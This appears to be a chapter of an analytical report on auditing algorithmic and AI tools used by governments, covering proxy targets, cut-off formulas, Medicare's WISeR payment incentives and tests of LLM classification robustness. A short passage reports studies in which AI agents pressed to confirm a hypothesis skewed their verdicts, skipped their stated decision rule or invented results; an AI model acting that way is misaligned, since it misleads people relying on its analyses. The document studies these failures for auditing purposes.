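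This comparison would be the easiest of the four to run in both directions. Once the AI has read the other states' codes, it can list the rules on which Virginia demands less as easily as those on which it demands more. Officials can then check whether people in the stricter states suffer fewer injuries.

An elected governor may choose to look only for excessive rules, and Youngkin was open about doing so. The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's leaflet *Regulatory Reduction* describes the aim less accurately. It says the goal is to "right-size" regulations, but a review with that goal would sometimes find that a rule is too limited.

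### Burdens on people who need something from the state

Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan use the word differently in *Administrative Burden* (2018), to mean the effort that government demands of people who claim a benefit or try to exercise a right. Claimants have to find out that a programme exists and whether they qualify, fill in the forms and produce the documents, and put up with the stress and stigma of applying. Herd and Moynihan argue that such burdens are often a way of making policy, because politicians can use them to keep people out of a programme without openly cutting it.

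Virginia's method captures some of this. The state stopped requiring a notary's stamp on certain childcare forms, which had been a particular nuisance for foster families. The leaflet also lists ending witness signatures on absentee ballots, which is projected to save $7.1 million a year. Someone who sees the signature as a safeguard against fraud could accept that figure and still oppose the change.

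In other cases, reducing burden in one sense increases it in the other. If a state requires hospitals to tell poor patients about financial help, deleting that duty relieves the hospitals and earns a credit, but patients then have to find out about the help themselves. If an agency must send claimants a form with their details already filled in, dropping that duty earns no credit, because the duty binds only the agency. Dropping it also doesn't count as an increase in burden, even though claimants now have to fill in the details themselves.

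The separate target for guidance raises the same problem on a larger scale. Virginia's Department of Social Services cut its guidance from about 1.5 million words to 181,000. Much of that text may have been obsolete, and shorter guidance is often clearer, but a word count doesn't show whether the department removed an old manual or the only explanation of who qualifies for help. A reviewer could check by asking a few people who might need that help to use the remaining guidance to work out whether they are eligible and how to apply.

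## Checking what counts as risk and how much risk triggers action

Virginia counted duties that anyone can find in its legal code, but a risk score estimates something nobody has observed yet, such as whether a benefit claim contains a serious error or whether a child will come to harm. Who ends up on the list depends largely on what the score predicts and how high it must be before officials act.

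### Following the chain of proxies

When analysts also lack records of their first proxy, they substitute another that is one step further from their office's goal. Passi and Barocas call the result a chain of proxies. In the car-loan project, the chain began with "quality" and ended with a credit score above 500.

The chain of stand-ins was longer than that at both ends. The company wanted better leads to keep dealers buying them, so "quality" was already a stand-in for keeping customers. At the other end, some of the credit scores were self-reported stand-ins, because federal law prevented the company from getting exact scores from the credit bureaus without each person's consent.

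The substitutions changed who could get a loan. The team first planned to match each person with the dealer most likely to finance them, which would have given almost everyone some chance of reaching a dealer. The later plan would have excluded a person with a score of 480, even if dealers had financed such people before.

Passi and Barocas do not conclude that the first plan was fairer. Matching would have reproduced any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, while a flat threshold might have sent them customers they would have overlooked. People who agree on these effects can still disagree about which plan is better. The team never debated this because it lacked the data for the first plan.

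When the project failed, a business analyst blamed the difficulty of telling apart people who all had fairly bad credit. He explained the failure in terms of the threshold and no longer mentioned the original question of what makes a good lead.

An examiner can reconstruct such a chain by writing down each step from the goal to the column of data, then looking for people who fit one description but not the next. In the car-loan project, that is someone with a score of 480 whom a dealer is willing to lend to. If such people are common, or mostly belong to one group, the office should have to defend substituting one description for the other.

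### Cost in place of illness

The best-known example of a bad proxy is the American health-care tool that estimated patients' costs instead of how sick they were. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines this commercial tool, which hospitals used to choose people with complex health needs for extra help, such as more nursing attention and easier appointments.

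Sick people usually cost more, so cost is a reasonable first guess at need. But Black patients in the study cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggested several reasons, including difficulty getting to a doctor, distrust of the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

Researchers compared the tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large teaching hospital with the patients' later costs and health. The tool treated the two groups about equally as a predictor of cost, but not as a measure of health. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores, and at that cut-off Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients (4.8 against 3.8). The researchers estimated that closing the gap in health would have raised the Black share of those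 put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The tool did not use race as an input, and testing how accurately it predicted cost would have revealed little wrong. The researchers therefore trained three new models on the same data, changing only what each model predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

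An examiner can repeat this experiment whenever the records contain a second plausible target. It shows how much the choice of target affects the list, but not which target is right. An insurer that wants to reduce its bills has a reason to predict cost, and might do so openly. The hospital's problem was that it said it was selecting for need but used a score that predicted cost.

The vendor repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost and health, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. In an October 2019 letter, New York regulators demanded that the vendor's parent company stop using the tool unless it could show that the tool did not discriminate. In 2024, the federal health department issued a rule against discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients. Under the rule,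 hospitals also had to look for tools that use traits such as race as an input, but that search could have missed this tool.

Hospitals have replaced many of their models since 2019, but a stronger model would still have left out the same patients, because it would only have predicted cost more accurately.

### What "risk" meant in Allegheny County

In health care, the researchers could compare the proxy with patients' actual illnesses, but this check isn't possible in child welfare because nobody has a complete record of which children suffered abuse or neglect.

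Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began using its Family Screening Tool in 2016. When someone reports a concern about a child, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. The tool searches county records on the people involved and produces a score from 1 to 20. "Risk" here meant the chance that the child would be removed from home within two years if the county investigated.

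In *The Devil is in the Details*, Gerchick, Jegede, Shah and colleagues (2023) examined the values in this design. The target, a child's removal, depends partly on the agency's actions, because a removal follows from an investigation and a decision to go to court as well as from harm to the child. If the county had been quicker to remove children from some families than from others in equal danger, a model trained on its records would learn to rate the first families as riskier.

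The researchers also looked at whom the tool counted as risky. Some inputs recorded whether a person had ever been in the county jail or used certain public services, so nothing a parent did later could remove the entry. Parents who pay for private treatment leave no comparable record with the county. The tool also gave each household the score of its highest-scoring child, which made a high score more likely for larger families. Black households were more likely to be labeled high-risk, and the researchers were also concerned about parents with disabilities.

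Each of these choices involves a view about how long the past should count against someone, or how much suspicion should fall on a whole household. None is obviously wrong. A parent's jail record from 15 years ago may help predict removal, and a screener worried about one child in a household of five has good reason to look at the highest score. The researchers' main point was that the developers had made policy through such design decisions.

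The county and the tool's developers have defended the design in published reports and press statements. They chose removal because it is a serious outcome and a judge has to approve it, so it depends less on the opinion of the agency's own staff. Screeners could already look up many of the same records by hand, though slowly and unevenly. The score informs only the decision to investigate, and supervisors can override it even when a high score would normally require an investigation. In a separate study, the developers found that children with high scores had also gone to hospital with injuries more often.

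The hospital study is the best part of this defence, because it tests the score against an outcome the agency did not decide. It is less informative about neglect, which accounts for most reports and rarely leads to a hospital visit. The argument about judges is weaker, since judges see only the families that the agency brings to court.

In 2022, Oregon stopped using a tool it had modelled on Allegheny's. The Associated Press reported in January 2023 that Justice Department lawyers were looking into whether the Allegheny tool discriminated against people with disabilities. Apparently no public finding has followed.

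### Deriving a cut-off

Even with a well-chosen target, someone must decide how high a score should be before anyone acts. Suppose the benefits office in the invented city scores each claim for the probability, *p*, that it contains a serious error. Let L_false be the loss from flagging a claim that has no serious error and L_miss the loss from failing to flag one that does, and suppose that correct decisions involve no loss.

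If the office flags the claim, it will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × L_false. If it leaves the claim alone, the expected loss is *p* × L_miss. Flagging is better when

(1 − *p*) × L_false < *p* × L_miss

Adding *p* × L_false to both sides and dividing by the sum of the losses gives the rule:

**flag when *p* > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)**

Only the ratio of the losses matters, so nobody has to assign an absolute value to either one. The ratio depends on what happens to people whose claims the office flags. If a clerk just phones the claimant, officials might consider a missed error nine times as bad as a needless call. The ratio of L_false to L_miss is then 1:9, and the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. If the office demands an interview and a folder of documents, they might consider the two mistakes equally bad, which gives a cut-off of 0.5. If it stops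 payments until the claimant proves the claim is correct, they might consider cutting off an honest family four times as bad as missing an error. The ratio is then 4:1, and the cut-off is 0.8.

Suppose the office has 1,000 claims and the scores are accurate on average, so that 20% of the claims scored 0.2 contain a serious error.

| Score | Claims | Claims with a serious error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 600 | 30 |
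| 0.20 | 200 | 40 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.70 | 60 | 42 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | 188 |

The next table shows the result of each cut-off. The last three columns add up the losses, counting the less serious mistake as 1.

| Cut-off | Flagged | Wrong flags | Missed errors | Loss at 1:9 | Loss at 1:1 | Loss at 4:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 242 | 30 | **512** | 272 | 998 |
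| 0.5 | 100 | 22 | 110 | 1,012 | **132** | 198 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 4 | 152 | 1,372 | 156 | **168** |

The list shrinks from 400 people to 40, although the model and the claims are the same in every row. Each cut-off has the lowest loss under its own ratio. The analyst can't use a statistical test to choose between the rows, because the choice depends on someone's judgment of how bad each mistake is.

The cut-off of 0.5 produces the fewest total mistakes (132), so an analyst told to make the tool "as accurate as possible" would choose it. But this total counts a wrong flag and a missed error as equally bad. If the office then uses the list to stop payments, it has accepted that weighting without discussing it.

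An examiner can also use the formula to work out the relative losses from the cut-off. A cut-off of *c* implies that the loss from acting needlessly and the loss from missing a real case are in the ratio *c* to 1 − *c*. If a city inspects buildings only when the probability of a serious fire-safety fault is at least 70%, it is treating a needless inspection as more than twice as bad as a missed fault (0.7 to 0.3), which few fire chiefs would say they believe.

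They may reply that they have only enough inspectors for the buildings above 70%. That is a good reason for a high cut-off, but the policy choice is then how many inspectors to fund, and the implied ratio shows the council the trade-off in its budget. The hospital in Obermeyer's study also selected a fixed share of patients, the top 3%, whatever their needs.

The formula requires real probabilities, but many scores are only ranks. An Allegheny score of 20, for example, did not mean that removal was certain. The formula also assumes that a given mistake is equally bad for everyone, although a month without benefits does more damage to a family with no savings. An office could give such families a higher cut-off for stopping payments, which would be another policy choice. Some losses are hard to compare at all, but an official who refuses to name a ratio still implies one by choosing a cut-off.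 HUD's instructions, which made deletion the default, reflected a similar judgment.

### Can the analyst leave the judgment to someone else?

The formula makes precise an argument Richard Rudner made in 1953. Rudner argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Anyone would demand more evidence about the drug, for ethical reasons. He concluded that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science.

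In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey rejected the first premise. He thought a scientist's job was to assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave it to other people to act on them, partly because the same finding can serve several purposes. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for animals but not for children, so no single decision to "accept" that it is safe could suit every user. If the scientist reports the probability, each user can apply their own standard.

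Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7, so the same problem arises for that hypothesis. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief in something is different from accepting a further hypothesis about that degree. He seems right, but his answer does not explain how a real scientist arrives at the number.

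In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas argued that scientists have to make uncertain judgments long before they report a result, and that mistakes in those judgments can also harm people. One of her examples was a set of rat liver slides from a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists examined the slides on three occasions and disagreed about how many showed cancer. A pathologist who counts every borderline slide as cancer is more likely to overstate the danger, which could lead to needless regulation, while one who counts none risks leaving people exposed. Pathologists make this choice for every borderline slide before anyone calculates a probability.

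Douglas argues that scientists may use their values to decide how much evidence is enough, but not as a substitute for evidence. A pathologist may call a doubtful slide cancer because missing a cancer would be worse than a false alarm. If the slide clearly shows no cancer, wanting dioxin banned does not justify calling it cancer.

Jeffrey's position amounts to proposing that tools show officials the scores and flag nothing. This would be an improvement in the benefits office. With the same scores, the clerk who makes phone calls could use a threshold of 0.1 and the manager who stops payments could use 0.8. The manager, instead of the analyst, would choose how many honest families lose their income, and would have to do so openly.

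But it would not remove policy judgments from the tool. The score is still the probability of an outcome that the analyst chose. Someone also had to decide whether each doubtful claim in the training records counted as a "serious error", which is the same kind of decision as judging a borderline slide. If past investigators gave people the benefit of the doubt in some neighbourhoods and not in others, the probabilities will reflect that, and adjusting the cut-off cannot correct it.

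The way the office displays the scores can also create a cut-off. If the screen shows claims above 0.7 in red, the designer has reintroduced the flag. Even a plain list sorted by score can do this. Staff with time to check 100 files will start at the top, and if the hundredth claim scores 0.7, that becomes a cut-off nobody chose. Two clerks may also stop in different places and treat identical claims differently. The office therefore still needs a written cut-off for each action, set by someone with the authority to decide how to weigh the two mistakes. A later government can change what follows from a score without changing the data, as one did with a tool for immigration detention.

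A prompt that asks a language model for a yes or a no raises Rudner's problem directly. The answer depends on how much doubt is acceptable for a yes, and whoever wrote the prompt has not specified that. Asking for a probability would show the doubt, but the office would have to compare those probabilities with checked cases before using them in the formula.

### Medicare and "wasteful" care

Officials who set a cut-off can also influence it through what they pay for. Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people and some disabled people, began a six-year trial called WISeR in January 2026. In six states, private companies use AI and clinicians to review requests for certain treatments, including steroid injections in the spine, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Doctors can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before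 Medicare pays.

The Federal Register notice that launched the trial (2025) defines wasteful spending as spending that could be cut without harming health or the quality of care. According to the *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, the companies check whether a request and its documents meet Medicare's coverage criteria. They do not directly estimate whether the spending is wasteful by the notice's definition. The coverage criteria are a better-founded target than a data field chosen for convenience, because they come from laws, regulations and published coverage decisions that predate the trial.

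It is still a proxy, because the guide also allows a company to refuse a request for technical errors, so a patient who needs an injection can get the same refusal as one who does not. Some waste also lies outside the target. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the selected services, and that their rising price is largely responsible for the growth in that spending. Reviewing requests has no direct effect on prices, which CMS has tried to reduce through a separate change in payment rates.

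The criteria do not specify how sure a reviewer must be before refusing a doubtful request, so how the companies are paid matters. The contractors that normally process Medicare claims are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, according to Hanson in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, a Newsweek report from November 2026. The WISeR companies instead receive a share of what Medicare does not spend. For each qualifying refusal, CMS takes the average Medicare payment for that treatment in the area and reduces it to allow for claims that Medicare would have denied anyway. It then pays the company 25% of the rest, subject to an adjustment for quality.

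Suppose the average payment is $4,000 and the reduction is 10%. The company earns 25% of $3,600, or $900, if it refuses the request and nothing if it approves it. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports that low quality scores cut payments by only 5 to 10%, based on documents that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. With a low score, the company would still earn at least $810 for the refusal.

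In the formula, a wrong flag is a refusal of care that meets the criteria, and a missed case is an approval of care that does not. A missed case always costs the company the $900 payment, while a wrong refusal costs it the payment only if someone gets the refusal reversed. Suppose each wrong refusal also costs the company $100 in extra staff time, and doctors get four out of five reversed. The average wrong refusal then earns the company 0.2 × $900 − $100 = $80. Counting only money, the loss from a wrong flag is negative, and the company would do best to refuse every request. With these invented figures, wrong refusals become unprofitable only when doctors get more than about 89% of them reversed.

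CMS disputes that the scheme rewards improper refusals, and several of its rules do discourage them. CMS explains in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that a clinician must confirm every refusal, which makes refusing more expensive than approving. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company pays for each review but can earn only one payment. CMS also audits decisions, so it would soon catch a company that planned to refuse everything, and it can withhold payments or remove a company from the trial.

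These rules offer the least protection when nobody contests a refusal. If a small practice gives up after one attempt, the company keeps its payment and has no further costs, because the patient's pain does not enter its accounts. The payment scheme therefore makes wrong refusals cheaper for the company than missed waste, at least where doctors have little time to contest them.

The exemption for reliable doctors creates a smaller conflict of interest. According to the CMS guide, a doctor qualifies by submitting at least ten requests and having at least 90% of them approved. After that, the doctor's requests no longer bring the company any payments. CMS limits the damage by forbidding companies to set the threshold above 90%, but the same company still decides whether to approve the requests that count towards it.

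An incentive doesn't show how the companies have behaved. Two of them refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one, Virtix, refused more than it approved, according to EFF. But CMS chose these treatments because it suspected waste, so a high refusal rate could be correct. Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, told CMS that it would approve every request until its software was ready, which would have earned it nothing.

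CMS raised doubts early, writing to Virtix in March about "denial patterns that raise questions". Hanson describes several such warnings to four of the six companies, most of them about backlogs and missing letters. Hanson notes that the warnings do not establish whether anyone lost necessary care. The evidence of delay is better. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone. Even a correct approval can therefore involve a loss from delay, which the simple formula leaves out.

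The scheme's authority is also in dispute. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, found that the notice substantially affects the rights of patients and doctors, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the trial. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but the bill stalled. The trial continues under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026.

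CMS could find out how the companies are resolving doubtful cases by having independent clinicians review a random sample of approvals and refusals, without telling them which were which. The sample should include refusals that nobody contested, because those are the ones the companies are paid for.

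## Testing how far the list depends on the criteria

Reading a tool's instructions turns up words and defaults that may reflect a policy stance, but it doesn't show how many results each one affects. A disputed definition might affect 3 rules out of 1,000, or 300. An examiner can find out by changing one thing at a time and rerunning the tool. This needs only the prompt, the cases and access to the same model, so outsiders could try most of these tests on the one-line question behind the humanities grants.

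### Running the tool again unchanged

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose the invented city's health department gives a model 1,000 rules and asks which are outdated, meaning that the problem the rule addressed has largely disappeared (definition A). The model flags 200. On a second run with the same prompt, it again flags 200, but only 180 rules are on both lists. Twenty rules dropped off and 20 joined, so 40 verdicts changed between identical runs. The examiner has to compare the number of changed verdicts in every later test with that 40.

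Even when developers turn the randomness down so far that the model repeats its answers, a borderline verdict may still depend on the exact wording of the prompt. The examiner should therefore also reword the definition without changing its meaning. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tried this on a prompt for labelling texts. Rearranging the clauses moved the share of texts with a given label by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while swapping in synonyms moved it by about 3, which could have been chance. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that labels were least stable in tasks that require interpretation, as applying "outdated" does. Taking the majority verdict across several wordings reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

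Passing both checks shows that a tool is consistent, whatever the merits of its definition.

### Swapping the definition

The examiner next replaces definition A with a rival, definition B, that a competent person would defend. Under B, a rule is outdated if it requires a method or technology that few people still use. The model flags 150 rules under B, 50 of which it also flagged under A.

| Change between the two runs | Rules flagged | On both lists | Overlap | Verdicts changed |
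|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 and 200 | 180 | 82% | 40 |
| Definition A in other words | 200 and 190 | 160 | 70% | 70 |
| Definition B instead of A | 200 and 150 | 50 | 17% | 250 |

The overlap is the number of rules on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For A and B, that is 50 / (200 + 150 − 50) = 50/300, or 17%. The verdict changes for 250 rules, the 150 that only A flags and the 100 that only B flags. Changing the definition therefore changes about six times as many verdicts as the noise does.

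An office could play down the disagreement by truthfully reporting that the two definitions agree on 75% of the rules. Most of that agreement comes from the 700 rules that neither flags. Lists of 200 and 150 rules drawn at random from the 1,000 would share about 30 (200 × 150 / 1,000), so sharing 50 is not much better than chance.

Some of the 250 changes are noise, which the examiner can identify by running each definition five times. If the model flags a rule in all five runs under definition A and in none under B, the definition caused the difference. If it flags the rule three times under A and twice under B, the difference is probably noise.

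The examiner should then read the rules that are on the list under A or B but not both. A rule that separates smoking from non-smoking tables is outdated only under A, because the city has since banned smoking in restaurants. A rule that tells restaurants to fax their fridge temperatures to the department every week is outdated under B but not under A, because food still spoils and fridges still need checking. Seeing these two rules side by side will help an official understand the choice better than any percentage would.

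As with the hospital tool that predicted cost, the comparison cannot show which criterion is right. A high overlap may also mean that the model used some other meaning of "outdated" instead of either definition. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested 64 versions of a prompt on each model and found that explicit classification rules did more than any other component to bring the models' labels closer to human ones, but the gain was small. To check whether the model applies the definitions, the examiner can choose 50 rules that the two should classify differently, label them by hand under each definition, and compare those labels with the model's.

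### From two lists to many

Researchers developed this kind of comparison because one set of data can support many reasonable analyses. Steegen et al. (2016) proposed a "multiverse analysis", in which researchers run every reasonable analysis and report all the results. They reanalysed a study that had linked women's fertility during the menstrual cycle to how religious they were, with opposite effects for single women and women in relationships. The original researchers had made five decisions when preparing the data, such as which days of the cycle count as fertile and whether a woman who is "dating or involved with only one partner" counts as single. In the first of the study's two samples, only seven of the 120 reasonable combinations of these decisions gave a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce.

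Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, added a way to see which decisions are responsible for a result. They plot the results in order of size and mark the choices that led to each one below it. Their example was a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. Of 1,728 reasonable analyses, 37 found statistically significant support for it. Most of the others pointed in the same direction, but too weakly to rule out chance. Changing almost any one of the original study's arbitrary choices made its result insignificant.

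The health department could combine three definitions, two models and two wordings to get 12 lists, then count how many lists contain each rule. A rule that doctors must report smallpox by telegram will probably be on all 12, so nobody needs to argue about it. If the fax rule is on four lists, all from definition B, whether it is listed depends on the definition, which somebody with authority should choose. If another rule is on six lists, all from the same model, whether it is listed depends on which supplier the city bought its model from.

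The count helps show where the dispute lies, but it should not be treated as a vote. Appearing on four of the 12 lists doesn't make the fax rule one-third outdated, because adding another definition like B would raise the share.

### How often the model or the prompt changes the conclusion

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this problem. It used 37 social science labelling tasks that people had already completed, such as deciding whether sentences from British party manifestos were economically left-wing or right-wing. The researchers had 18 models repeat the tasks with five to seven prompts each, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses. One was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic sentences than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis first with the human labels and then with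 each set of model labels.

The best models led to a different conclusion from the human labels for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest for about half. These errors occurred without anyone seeking a particular result. Someone who was seeking one could nearly always have created or hidden a significant difference by choosing the model and prompt. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one in 94.4% of cases. Where they did show a difference, some combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. Restricting the choice to the seven best models still allowed a false difference in about 70% of cases.

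The researchers also found that broad features of the prompt, such as its level of detail or whether it included examples, explained less than 1% of the variation they could account for. This is compatible with the other finding because, although a more detailed prompt is not much safer on average, a person who can try several prompts and models needs only one combination that gives the desired answer.

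These figures don't transfer directly to a list of rules. Baumann and colleagues measured conclusions about differences between groups, many of them close to the threshold of statistical significance, and models have improved since. But the error rate varied widely by task, from as low as 5% for detecting humour to above 65% for some models on political ideology and on how a text frames an issue. Judging whether a rule is "burdensome" is surely more like classifying ideology than detecting humour.

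The choice of model is also hard to defend in advance. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) compared many methods of text analysis on one published study and found that larger language models did not do better, and that new models appear faster than researchers can validate them. An office that runs only one model should at least check a sample of the model's verdicts by hand. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, 100 human labels alone protected against false positives better than much larger sets that mixed human and model labels without correction.

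### Reversing the question

Some tools prompt the model only about whether to delete a rule. The examiner can ask the same model the opposite question and count the contradictions. If the model answers yes to both "Should the city delete this rule?" and "Should the city keep this rule?", the verdict depends on which question is asked. If this happens with 60 of the 200 flagged rules, those 60 are on the list because the office asked about deleting rules rather than keeping them.

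Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, ran a similar test on 16 models and 14 moral dilemmas, such as whether a hospital should override a patient's refusal of treatment. They asked each model 30 times whether it agreed that someone "should" act and 30 times whether they "should not". Four small models supported the action 24% of the time under the first wording but rejected the prohibition 77% of the time under the second. Commercial models were mostly steadier, but several shifted substantially, and agreement among all the models fell from 73% to 59%. Removing the randomness did not reduce the effect, so noise cannot explain it. Switching on step-by-step reasoning more than halved the effect in one model.

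The yes-or-no format exaggerated the problem by turning hedged answers into firm ones. People who read a sample of the answers found that this had overstated real support for the action by 38%. A model can also reject both "should" and "should not" without contradicting itself, because an action can be allowed without being required. For rules, the missing middle option is usually to amend them. A reversal test should therefore offer "amend" and "cannot tell" as answers, and count only clear contradictions.

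*FramingQA* (2026) tested nine models and found that a model could score well on average and still have almost no robustness to how the questions were framed.

Asking for only one side of the argument is different from reversing the question. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a model summaries of study results with different instructions. When the study had found a real effect and the instruction was neutral, all 30 reports were correct. When the instruction was to look only for weaknesses, 29 of 30 reports wrongly cast doubt on the effect, even though the instruction didn't ask for anything false. When the data showed another explanation for the apparent effect, none of the 120 reports was wrong, whatever the instruction. Another model graded the reports and may have made errors, but the pattern is still a good reason for caution. A prompt that asks only for reasons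 to keep a rule can distort the reading as badly as one that asks only for reasons to delete it. An examiner who runs both learns how much the instruction can change the verdict, and should not treat either list as the correct one.

### Taking out the aim

A prompt may also reveal what its author hopes to find. Researchers call a model's tendency to go along with its user "sycophancy", although Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that researchers use the word for quite different behaviours.

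Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had AI agents run nearly 5,000 complete data analyses, using four models and three datasets. One version of the instructions described the hypothesis as implausible, another described it as plausible, and the most extreme encouraged the agent to search for an analysis that supported it. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most encouraging version than under the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible made a modest difference. Excluding the third of analyses that a separate AI auditor rejected as unsound narrowed the gap but did not close it.

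Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found much the same with two newer agents that tested whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Telling the agents that the researcher opposed immigration changed their methods but not their overall verdicts. An explicit instruction to look for supporting results raised the share of Claude Code's verdicts that favoured the hypothesis from 10% to 90%, although its numerical estimates hardly changed. The shift came mostly from the agent leaving out the rule it was supposed to use to turn estimates into a verdict.

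If this holds for tools that flag rules, an examiner should worry less about a sentence on the mayor's general views than about an instruction to find as many cases as possible. The examiner can test the sentence's effect by deleting it and rerunning the tool. If the list shrinks from 200 rules to 130, the sentence added about 70 flags, allowing for the usual variation between runs.

The examiner should also mix in a few cases with no usable information. According to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), pressing two agents to confirm published results did not lower their overall accuracy. But where the agents had correctly reported that an analysis could not be completed, the pressure led them to invent results. Testing with a few blank contracts would have exposed a similar fault, the one that put ceiling-lift maintenance on the veterans' department's list.

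### Changing one detail

The examiner can test whether a feature of a case affects the verdict by making two copies of the case that differ only in that feature. Economists have long tested employers this way. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés and varied whether the applicant had a distinctively Black name.

Suppose the examiner takes 100 of the health department's rules and writes each one twice, once for street vendors and once for restaurants. The model gives both versions the same verdict in 82 pairs, flags only the vendors' version in 15, and flags only the restaurants' version in three. If noise were the only cause, each difference would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as lopsided as 15 to 3 would occur less than 1% of the time.

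Before running this test, the office should write down which details are supposed to matter. Under a 20-year age test, changing a rule's date from 1961 to 2021 should change the verdict. The council should decide whether vendors and restaurants get the same treatment, since vendors may have less money to spend on compliance or no fixed kitchen to inspect. The examiner should discard pairs in which the swap produces nonsense, such as a vendor's cart with a fire exit. *DeFrame* (2026) found that a model's measured bias changes with positive or negative framing, so it makes sense to run each pair with both the "delete" and the "keep" question.

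### Which way past corrections pushed

Every clarification in the veterans' department prompt concerned contracts that the tool had missed. An office that has saved its old prompts can test for a similar one-sided pattern by running every version on the same cases. Suppose six successive versions flag 120, 135, 150, 170, 185 and 200 rules, so that each of the five corrections made the list longer. If each correction had been equally likely to lengthen or shorten the list, all five would go in the same direction one time in 16, which is suggestive but far from conclusive.

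To check whether the first version had simply missed too many rules, the examiner draws a random sample of the rules it flagged and the rules it passed over, and looks for mistakes in both. If the first version wrongly flagged many rules and wrongly omitted many others, but the team corrected only the omissions, the corrections reflect a preference for a longer list.

AI agents may increasingly do the revising. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes a way to estimate how likely an agent analysing data is to select an analysis because the result looks favourable, by replaying its work on random parts of the data. It also warns against relying on agents to correct this themselves. An agent that rewrites a prompt after seeing the list has the same opportunity to select a version for its result, though nobody seems to have applied the method to a government tool.

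### Who chooses the rival definitions

Every comparison between definitions depends on someone deciding which alternatives are reasonable. Simonsohn and colleagues accept that competent researchers will disagree about this, and Bertran and colleagues concede that what counts as a "reasonable" analysis depends on the standards one chooses. The analyst who wrote definition A is unlikely to choose well alone, because the alternatives they think of will probably resemble A.

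*Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) describes a procedure for collecting the options from a wider group. A public office could go beyond experts and ask a vendors' association, a restaurant owner, a food inspector and a patients' group how each would define "outdated". They will tend to favour definitions that suit them, but this does little harm if the office records who proposed each one, because the purpose is to find out where people disagree.

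Most people can react to an example, though few can write a definition from scratch. In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026), participants saw a model's possible answers arranged by the decisions behind them. One participant traced a set of bad answers to one early assumption, then added three instructions to the model's written guidelines. That is one person's experience, but the arrangement would suit a public meeting. The health department could show a dozen of the rules that move between lists, grouped by the change in definition that causes the move. A food inspector who sees the fax rule might say that the fax machine is outdated but the temperature check is not. That would be a third definition, under which the office corrects the rule and keeps it.

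Whoever has authority over the tool can then choose among the definitions knowing which rules each would remove.

### Can an examiner make any criterion look arbitrary?

A defender of the tool can object that this approach is unfair, because an examiner who may pick any rival definition can make any list look arbitrary. If the examiner defines an outdated rule as one with an odd number of words, the resulting list will overlap with the health department's about as much as a random list would, which proves nothing about the department.

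In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) make a more careful version of this complaint about research. Five decisions with two options each produce 32 possible analyses. If one option in each pair is clearly better, only one of the 32 analyses, about 3%, is fully justified, and the other 31 can hide a real finding. The number of results then makes the exercise look thorough. Del Giudice and Gangestad want researchers to establish first whether the options are equivalent, some are better than others, or nobody yet knows.

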